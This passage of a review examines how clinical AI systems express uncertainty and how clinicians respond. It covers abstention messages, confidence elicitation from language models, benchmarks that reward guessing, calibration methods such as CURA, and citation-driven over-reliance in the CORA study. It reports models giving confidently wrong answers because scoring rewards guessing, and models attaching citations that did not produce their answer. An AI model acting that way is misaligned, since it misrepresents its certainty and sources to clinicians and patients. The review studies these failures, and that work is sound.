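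Studies of breast screening make the first explanation plausible. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compares 20 readers who examined mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas and 19 who examined the same images without it. When a patient had cancer but the software marked nothing on the images, readers with the software recalled the patient 21% of the time, against 46% for readers without it. The gap remained, at 33% against 54%, when the researchers excluded cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram. The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop among ten British readers who were each tested twice. Working alone, they detected a median of 71% of the cancers that a newer AI had missed.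 Six weeks later, when they saw the AI's output, the median was 39%.

In both studies, though, when the software flagged nothing, it had found nothing suspicious, so readers had reason to give that some weight, even if they gave it too much. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label was also somewhat reassuring, because sepsis was less common in hours with that label than overall. The message in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment was not meant to reassure clinicians at all. They may have treated it, out of habit, like the output of other software, which meant something different, but nobody has shown that they did.

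The difficulty ratings fit this explanation poorly. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated difficulty at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with all the predictions and 1.27 with abstention. A clinician who read "defers to you" as "no pneumonia" would have had one fewer question to answer and might have found the case easier. But the differences are small, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test them for significance.

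Experience with clinical decision support tools may limit the rise in false negatives when the AI abstains. Among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used such a tool in practice, false negatives rose from 30% without AI to 43% after an abstention. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and did not test it for significance, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the group that saw abstentions. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Medical training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because false negatives rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners. People who have seen such tools fail may be less inclined to read meaning into an abstention, but other differences between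 the groups could also explain the result.

### Whether a different message would help

In an earlier experiment, people made better decisions when they were told that an AI had deferred to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 lay participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had been too uncertain to classify any of the 80 photographs by itself. Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a notice that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both.

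Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Adding the AI's predictions lowered accuracy on average. On photographs that the AI had classified wrongly, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made participants concentrate harder because it signalled a difficult image.

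The results may differ from those of the hospital experiment because the tasks differed. The Serengeti participants answered one question per photograph, so when the AI abstained they had no other prediction to rely on. The clinicians had three questions, and often still saw scores for the other two. A blank beside one disease in a list may also look like an all-clear, whereas "The AI deferred" doesn't suggest either answer to whether an animal is present. The participants and the stakes differed too, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

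Two other studies with lay users leave the main question open. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether short descriptions referred to a laptop or a jacket. On ambiguous descriptions, they were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% when the software abstained and 42% with wrong suggestions. People rated the abstaining software as no less competent or trustworthy than the others, which should reassure developers who fear that admitting uncertainty will drive users away. But nobody worked without software, so the study can't show whether people did as well when it abstained as they would have alone.

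*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's abstention changes how people respond to its later advice. In the preregistered experiment, 455 people made financial decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes displayed "No advice available". Among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, abstention raised acceptance of the AI's later advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which was not a statistically reliable difference. If clinicians respond like the self-described experts, abstention could affect both the decision left to them and how they treat the AI's next answer. The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment does not show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad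 advice.

None of these experiments tested how clinicians respond to different wordings. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, so that staff remember to consider a condition on which the AI has deferred. A hospital could also try a more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: this is not a negative result", or hide all three scores whenever the AI abstains on one. Hiding all three would avoid showing scores for only some conditions, but clinicians would also lose the predictions that had improved their treatment decisions.

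## What language models say about their own certainty on medical questions

A clinician who consults a general-purpose language model gets prose instead of a risk score, and the prose usually reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. Researchers have tried several ways to get a usable confidence figure from these models. They have also tested whether models decline to answer when a careful doctor would, and whether readers take notice when a model hedges.

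### Asking, reading probabilities and repeating the question

The simplest way to gauge a model's certainty is to ask how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the number changes with the wording of the request. Models trained for conversation are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A doctor who types in her own diagnosis and asks how likely it is may therefore get a lower number than if the model had proposed it.

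A second method estimates confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculate a probability for each one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how long medical terms distort the average of these probabilities. A model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning, in five tokens. The first had a low probability, but it made the others highly predictable, and the average came to 0.754. If the first token has a probability of 20% and the other four 95% each, the average is 80%, although the probability of the whole phrase is only 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or about 16%. Multiplying the probabilities avoids that error but penalises long names, since a diagnosis of ten tokens at 95% each would score 60%. The probabilities also aren't always available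 to outsiders, because OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Agreement shows what answer the model tends to give, which may differ from what the patient is likely to have. A patient who reports only a fever could have influenza, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained on far more text about influenza may answer "influenza" every time and so appear certain.

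None of these methods checks whether the patient has supplied enough information. Stomach pain and a fever fit food poisoning, but they also fit appendicitis and a urinary infection. A model that answers "food poisoning" with high confidence may turn out to be right, but those symptoms alone would not justify that confidence.

### Confidence as a consultation unfolds

To test this, Ren and colleagues took 583 cases from three sources: synthetic patients, doctor-patient dialogues and medical licensing exams. They revealed each case in six steps, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record, and asked two models for a diagnosis at every step. They compared 27 versions of the three methods, but could use only 11 on GPT-4.1 because its internal figures were not available. Both models became steadily more accurate as they received more information. The table shows the correlation between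 confidence and accuracy for some of the methods, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and method | Synthetic patients | Dialogues | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for a number | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, share of repeated answers that agree | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1, asked for a number | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1, share of repeated answers that agree | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
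| Llama-3.1, token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |

Asking did best on these correlations, but they are easy to over-read. Each appears to be based on six points, one average for each amount of information. If a model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60% while its stated confidence rose from 85% to 95%, the correlation could be perfect even though the model was still far too confident. A high correlation also doesn't mean that confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. On the exam cases, asking had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 but separated them poorly, and measuring agreement worked best. The benchmark did not report calibration error, so its results can't show whether diagnoses given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

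Ren and colleagues propose a method, MedConf, that deals directly with missing information. The model first suggests a diagnosis, say appendicitis. Software retrieves medical texts on appendicitis, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each marked by importance. It then labels every symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it, or missing, and gives an overall score. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the score was 30 out of 100 because the patient had not mentioned several decisive symptoms.

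On the synthetic patients, MedConf raised Llama-3.1's AUROC by 0.129 over the average of the 27 other methods. Some of those methods were close to useless, so the gain over the best of them was presumably smaller. The list of symptoms may help a doctor more than the score, because she can use it to decide what to ask next.

### Whether models abstain when they should

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain*, using about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams and AMBOSS, a company that makes study material for doctors. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative clue, and one with both changes. The models included open ones of various sizes and four from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-4.1.

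Human reviewers checked 49 of the questions with a missing clue and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models in this part of the study, all from the Qwen family, abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the 11 that the reviewers thought answerable. Most of the abstentions were therefore justified, but the fact that a model answered a question was very little evidence that the question was answerable.

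Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step made much difference. Turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less. Adding an option to abstain had the strongest effect, and it raised the models' measured uncertainty more than removing the key clue did. Part of that rise may come from the way Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty. They counted the answer options that conformal prediction kept as plausible, and adding an option allows a higher count.

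The instructions may also have discouraged abstention, because they stated that one option was correct and included the line "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A medical student given the same instructions would probably guess too. The result is therefore better evidence of how models behave in exams than of how they would respond if a doctor asked them to say when information was missing.

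Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked them to give a confidence figure with each answer. Only GPT-5 was comparatively well calibrated. It answered 82% to 84% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was slightly lower than that.

The researchers also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings removed no information, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers regard it as a failure when confidence stays high despite a warning, but a calibrated model that is equally accurate with and without the warning should also be equally confident.

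In another version, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. The question still contained all its original information, but the right answer was no longer listed. A doctor who knew that answer would want to reply "none of these", so the models' choices are clearer evidence of a failure to reject bad answers than of a failure to notice missing information.

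Tahermazandarani and colleagues measure the share of all answers that are both wrong and stated with high confidence, a simple method that a hospital could copy. The sore-throat program gave 200 of its 300 diagnoses 90% confidence and got 60 of those wrong, so it would score 20% (60 of 300). Unlike expected calibration error, this measure does not count underconfidence, only the errors most likely to mislead.

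GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in these tests of confidence and abstention, so the figures are out of date for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5's result is a reason to expect that some of the older failures have shrunk.

### Final diagnoses and open differentials

Doctors often express uncertainty as a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms and that further tests might rule out. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could produce one. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the patient's history and continued with the differential, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Every model worked through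 every case three times.

All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the facts, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study. But they often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. Marc Succi, who led the work, told Managed Healthcare Executive that this was "exactly the kind of gap that matters in real clinical care". Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

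The scoring made the gap look wider than it was. On the differential questions, the models had to select every option that applied, and an answer failed if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. If a question lists eight conditions and a model judges each correctly 82% of the time, it would get all eight right only 0.82⁸, or 20%, of the time, and so fail 80% of such questions. The study also reported an accuracy measure that evidently gave some credit for partly correct answers. The gap was much smaller on that measure but still substantial, with differentials scoring about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses.

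The failure rate also doesn't show that the models settled on one answer too early, because listing too many conditions counted as a failure just as listing too few did. Rao and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence. A direct test of premature certainty would count how many plausible conditions each model left out and how often one of them turned out to be the cause.

Newer models generally did better. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the study's overall score, compared with 0.67 for the rest, although the researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off. The cases are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. That could raise the scores for final diagnosis in particular, since an online discussion of a case is likely to name the disease.

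The models performed worst early in a consultation, when several diagnoses are still possible and a second opinion would be most useful to a clinician. A doctor who had tried a model on completed cases would have seen its best performance and might expect the same at the start of a consultation.

### Why training rewards guessing

Some overconfidence comes from the way developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

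Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions, and both can answer only 72 of them. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 28 and scores 72. The second guesses, gets 7 of the 28 right by luck, and scores 79. A developer who wants to top the rankings would choose the second model, although it gave 21 wrong answers without marking them as guesses.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to an earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. One model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. Later training could teach a model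 to admit ignorance here, but the scoring discourages doing so.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training. The models' calibration worsens when developers then train them to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, even if their accuracy improves. This later training can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user. If a doctor mentions her own suspicion, the model may then appear to confirm it.

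The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each test would state a confidence target and deduct points for wrong answers to match it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with a probability c of being right can expect to earn c − (1 − c) × k by answering, which is above zero only if

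c > k / (k + 1)

For a target of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 3 points, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6. In the test above, the model that answered "I don't know" when unsure would still score 72, while the one that guessed would score 72 + 7 − 63 = 16.

The formula has the same form as the treatment threshold, with the penalty for a wrong answer in place of the harm of needless treatment. It also has the same main difficulty, because the right penalty depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong suggestion on a list that a doctor will check does little harm, but a wrong drug dose may do a great deal. A stated target can be adjusted to the use, since the same model could answer at one target and abstain at another.

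This scoring teaches a model when to answer but not what probability to state. For that, developers could use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. If a program is right 70% of the time, stating 90% gives a score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, while stating 70% gives 0.21. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that rankings include a calibration score beside accuracy, which would be easier to introduce because the existing scores could stay as they are.

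### CURA, a repair for risk predictions

Developers can also train a model to be less certain where it tends to be wrong. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this at Washington University in St. Louis with three small language models. Each model reads a patient's hospital note and returns only one number, such as the risk that the patient will die within a week of leaving hospital.

CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment) begins with ordinary training on past notes and outcomes. The language model then stays fixed and serves only to turn each note into a list of numbers, so that patients with similar notes get similar lists. Several small prediction programs use these lists to estimate the risk, and CURA averages their estimates. It trains them with three penalties:

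- The first is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong outcome.
- The second compares the estimate's uncertainty with how wrong it was, so that a confident mistake costs far more than a confident correct prediction.
- The third compares the estimate with what happened to the most similar patients. If the estimate is 5% but 30 of the 100 nearest patients died, this penalty pulls it towards 30%. The pull is strongest where the neighbours' outcomes are most mixed.

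Wang and colleagues tested the method on five predictions, using one hospital's records from the MIMIC database. The table gives their results on three of the five for BioGPT, the model they feature. The last row gives a simple baseline calculated from the share of patients with each outcome.

| | Death within 7 days | Death within 30 days | Discharge within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 0.88% | 2.87% | 0.74% |
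| AUROC, ordinary training | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.587 |
| AUROC, CURA | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.594 |
| Brier score, ordinary training | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Brier score, CURA | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Brier score if every patient got the average risk | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

CURA improved the Brier score on all five tasks without harming discrimination. Two common alternatives, averaging the predictions of several models or of several randomly altered copies of one model, made little difference. For deaths within a week, the second penalty alone cut the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.019, and adding the third cut it to 0.015.

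The last row shows that a program that assigned every patient the average risk would have had a better Brier score than CURA on all three tasks, though it couldn't have ranked them by risk. CURA's ranking of patients is useful, at least for deaths after discharge, but its percentages still seem fairly inaccurate. One likely reason is that the training gives extra weight to the rare patients who die, which keeps the model from ignoring them but tends to push its estimates too high. Rescaling the percentages afterwards might correct this without changing the ranking.

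CURA's measure of uncertainty is also limited, because Wang and colleagues calculate it from the predicted risk. It is lowest near 0% or 100% and highest at 50%, so when nearly every patient's risk is well below 50%, higher uncertainty simply means higher risk. The model could give a low risk to a patient unlike anyone in its training data, and that prediction would appear certain. COMPOSER's check was built to catch this case.

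CURA seems to make falsely reassuring predictions rarer. Wang and colleagues counted patients who had the outcome even though the model had given them a low risk and low uncertainty. CURA had the lowest rate of such cases on four of the five tasks. If a hospital let the model handle the patients whose predictions were least uncertain, CURA would also miss fewer deaths than the alternatives for most sizes of that group.

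No clinician used CURA's output in these tests. *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know* quotes Chenyang Lu, who heads the laboratory, as saying that calibrated uncertainty could help doctors judge when to follow AI. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities gained nothing from them on average, which is a reason to test Lu's claim before assuming it. CURA also needs access to a model's internal workings, so a hospital can't apply it to a commercial chatbot.

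Another approach is to change the form of the answer. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical-image model to give a probability for every option on a list instead of writing out its choice. In three of four types of task, one measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a version of the same model that wrote text. Accuracy was similar, except that the new version was worse at counting blood cells. The new version also received more detailed training signals, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement. Someone must list the possible answers in advance, so the approach suits X-ray reports better than open questions from doctors.

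### How readers respond to hedges

An accurate statement of doubt helps only if it changes what the reader does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that in earlier experiments, people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people trusted them less, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from people following fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

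The participants were not clinicians, who can draw on their own knowledge and may react less to phrasing. The wording that worked best also has the same weakness as HECTOR's humble messages, because a model can add it to any answer, right or wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling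 right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the questions were not medical, but the finding about length matters to clinicians, who may take a detailed answer as a sign of careful reasoning. Citations can have a similar effect. The result also suggests that some of the problem lies in the wording, which is easier to change than the model. But the reworded answer can only be as reliable as the model's internal confidence, and Ren and colleagues found that internal confidence signals worked well on one set of medical cases and badly on another.

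### Fewer disclaimers and new promises

Disclaimers, the crudest way for models to express doubt, nearly disappeared while researchers were looking for better ways. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models warned that they were not a doctor or could not give medical advice. Language models included such a warning in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpreted medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

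Losing these general warnings may matter little to clinicians. It matters more to patients, who may not realise that an answer needs checking. To both groups, an answer without a warning can seem more authoritative than the same answer did with one in 2022. The loss would matter less if statements about the particular answer had replaced the general warnings, but a count of disclaimers can't show whether this has happened.

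The documents in which developers set out how their models should behave include promises about how the models express confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In later editions, OpenAI asks for particular care when a mistake could have serious consequences. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. It also discourages needless caveats.

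Both documents reject the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because they treat a confident error as worse than no answer. But OpenAI only ranks the two and doesn't specify how much worse the error is, which determines when a model should abstain. If a confident error is only slightly worse than no answer, a model should still guess most of the time. If the penalty is 3 points, it should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

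Under Anthropic's rule, models should be honest about their confidence, but this does not guarantee that they are well calibrated. Doctors could judge a model's calibration if developers published calibration results for medical questions with each release, as they already do for accuracy on many tests.

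## Physicians who judged an AI's answers by its citations

Many clinical AI tools support their answers with citations instead of a stated confidence. American physicians send more than a million questions a day to one of them, OpenEvidence, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). A citation gives a physician something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look well founded. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment from the German Cancer Research Center in which physicians answered more questions correctly with an assistant that cited its sources. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct answer.

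### How CORA finds and cites its sources

The assistant, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches a library of medical texts and uses a language model to answer from what it finds. For this experiment, the library held 72 European guidelines on skin conditions and a dermatology textbook. CORA handles a question in four steps.

1. One language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
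2. Software retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The first model judges whether the passages contain enough information. If not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. A second language model receives the ten best passages, answers from them alone and lists the ones it used.

That list becomes the citations. CORA checks that it has found enough material before it answers, but it doesn't check afterwards that the cited passages support the answer.

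Retrieval made little difference to accuracy on exam questions. Llama-4 Scout, the model that wrote the answers for the physicians, gained 1.4 percentage points from it, and GPT-5 gained 0.3. These figures cover only the 45% of questions for which CORA classified its passages as sufficient. Retrieval helped more with open-ended questions about case reports too recent for the models to have learned, raising Llama 4's accuracy from 51% to 62%.

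### Corrected answers and overturned ones

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, all from the group where CORA had classified its passages as sufficient. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted. They marked each passage as supporting the answer or not, and were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

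The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, who still changed it, so some of the changes probably came from being asked twice.

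The gain doesn't prove that the physicians judged the advice well. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who copied it every time would have been right more often than those who used their judgement.

Chanda and colleagues therefore looked at the decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians adopted right advice 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). Both rates differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

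| | Support seen | No support seen |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support in the AI's citations were good at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected two thirds of the right advice. Those who saw support gave up their first answer in most cases, whether it was wrong (77%) or right (65%).

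### Why a good sign can mislead

Apparent support did predict that CORA was right. The percentages in the study imply the following counts for all 736 decisions.

| | Support seen | No support seen |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 522 | 122 |
| CORA wrong | 46 | 46 |

The support physicians saw in CORA's citations was only weak evidence that an answer was right. CORA was right 87.5% of the time overall and 92% of the time when physicians saw support, a difference of less than five points. Physicians saw support for 81% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

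A physician who has reached a different answer also has more reason to doubt CORA's supported answers than their overall accuracy of 92% would justify. When support appeared and only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right, CORA was wrong in 23 of 144 decisions (16%), twice its error rate for supported answers overall.

Hospitals rely on physicians to catch the AI's mistakes, and a physician is best placed to do so when she already has the right answer. If the AI is wrong in such a case, any support she sees for its answer steers her toward the mistake, even if such support is useful in other cases. This weakens her check on the AI when the patient needs it.

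Physicians need a better way to tell when changing an answer would correct a mistake and when it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Making them more or less willing to follow the AI in general would improve one rate and worsen the other. If they had never changed an answer after seeing support, they would have kept 15 more right answers but lost 93 corrections.

Average accuracy hides the problem because only 48 of the 736 decisions involved wrong advice to a physician whose first answer was right. A system that led to 87 corrections and overturned no right answers would have had the same average as CORA, 82.6%. The average would also be lower where the AI made more errors. CORA's lower accuracy on recent case reports suggests that this may happen with unusual patients, for whom doctors are most likely to want help.

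### How far to trust the result

The figures for wrong advice are based on 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals reflect only differences between physicians. Up to three physicians, and perhaps more, answered the same question, so a few persuasive passages could explain a large share of the 23 decisions.

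A more serious weakness is that Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. The physicians rated it themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already half believed the answer may have rated the passage more generously because of that belief. Unsure physicians may also have been quicker both to see support and to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues call these estimates observational and propose an experiment that would settle the matter. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

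The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answers without citations, and this gap matters most for anyone deciding whether to display citations. Physicians resisted 65% of the wrong advice overall, but nobody knows whether they would have resisted more or less of it without citations. Citations may even have helped on balance, because physicians who see that a cited passage doesn't support an answer can recognize that the answer is bad.

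Two experiments with lay people did include answers without citations. In one, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Citations raised their trust in the answers, though random links raised it less. People checked the links for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did and found a more encouraging result. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. When the answers came without explanations, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and 45 people wrote that they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it. However,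 189 of the 308 never opened a source.

CORA's physicians had to rate every passage, so they probably read more closely than they would in a clinic. They also didn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and a respected name could make a citation even more persuasive.

All the answers came from one open model, which Chanda and colleagues chose partly because a hospital can run it on its own computers. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and should make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may come with better-chosen sources and be harder for physicians to reject.

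### Whether a citation is a statement of confidence

Clinicians tend to see citations as a reason to trust an AI's answers. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, checking an AI's references gave doctors a sense of security. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that showed previews of its source texts. They rated the chatbot with previews higher for verifiability (84% versus 35%) and preferred it for trust.

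But a citation does not show how confident the model is. CORA attached passages to right and wrong answers alike, so the physicians had to read the passages to learn anything from them. Citations would come closer to a statement of confidence if the system omitted them, or marked them as weak, whenever the support was poor. CORA could base such a warning on its existing check of whether its passages are sufficient, but that check is fallible. CORA had judged its passages sufficient for every question in the experiment, yet for about a fifth of the questions that three physicians rated, at least two of the three found no supporting passage.

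A citation does imply other claims, which can be true or false. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. They argue that the usual citation display often answers only the first. For example, a passage may cover the right disease and drug but not the dose.

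A citation also suggests that the model took its answer from the cited source, but it may not have. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations lacked this connection. The model seemed to answer from what it had learned in training and add a source that fitted. Such a source may still support the answer, so a physician can't detect the problem by reading it. Whether the passage establishes the answer matters more for her patient, but a developer who expects better sources to produce better answers needs to know whether the model uses them.

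### Checking the support automatically

Before a physician sees a claim or its cited source, a second language model can compare the two and decide whether the source supports every detail. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven older models.

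Newer models can quote a source exactly and still leave part of a claim unsupported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation. The best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98% of its claims but fully supported only 37%. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin but not the starting week. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the text the model had read, and a further search raised the share of supported claims to 85%. In many cases, therefore, the fault was in the choice of quotation and not in the advice.

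An automatic check can also be stricter than a doctor. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 and physicians agreed on 91% of citations. Most disagreements were about claims that needed one small step of medical reasoning. For example, a source advised against a drug when a measure of kidney function was below 30, and it was cited for the claim that a patient with a value of 72 needed no dose change. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

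A strict citation check can also do harm, because physicians who see no support reject good advice too. For example, a check might have flagged half of the 23 cases in which the physician was right and CORA's wrong answer appeared to have support, and a fifth of the 121 in which the physician was wrong and CORA was right. If physicians had treated a flagged citation like one they found unsupportive themselves, they would have kept about 7 more right answers but made about 10 fewer corrections. At these rates, a check has to flag misleading citations at about four times the rate of sound ones to improve average accuracy. A hospital that considered an overturned right answer worse than a missed correction could accept a lower ratio.

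Automatically checking and rewriting an answer can introduce new errors. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, software compared each fact in an answer with medical guidelines and rewrote those it classified as false. The process improved 50% of the answers to real questions from cancer specialists' case meetings and made 7.5% worse. It took about ten times as much computation as writing the original answer.

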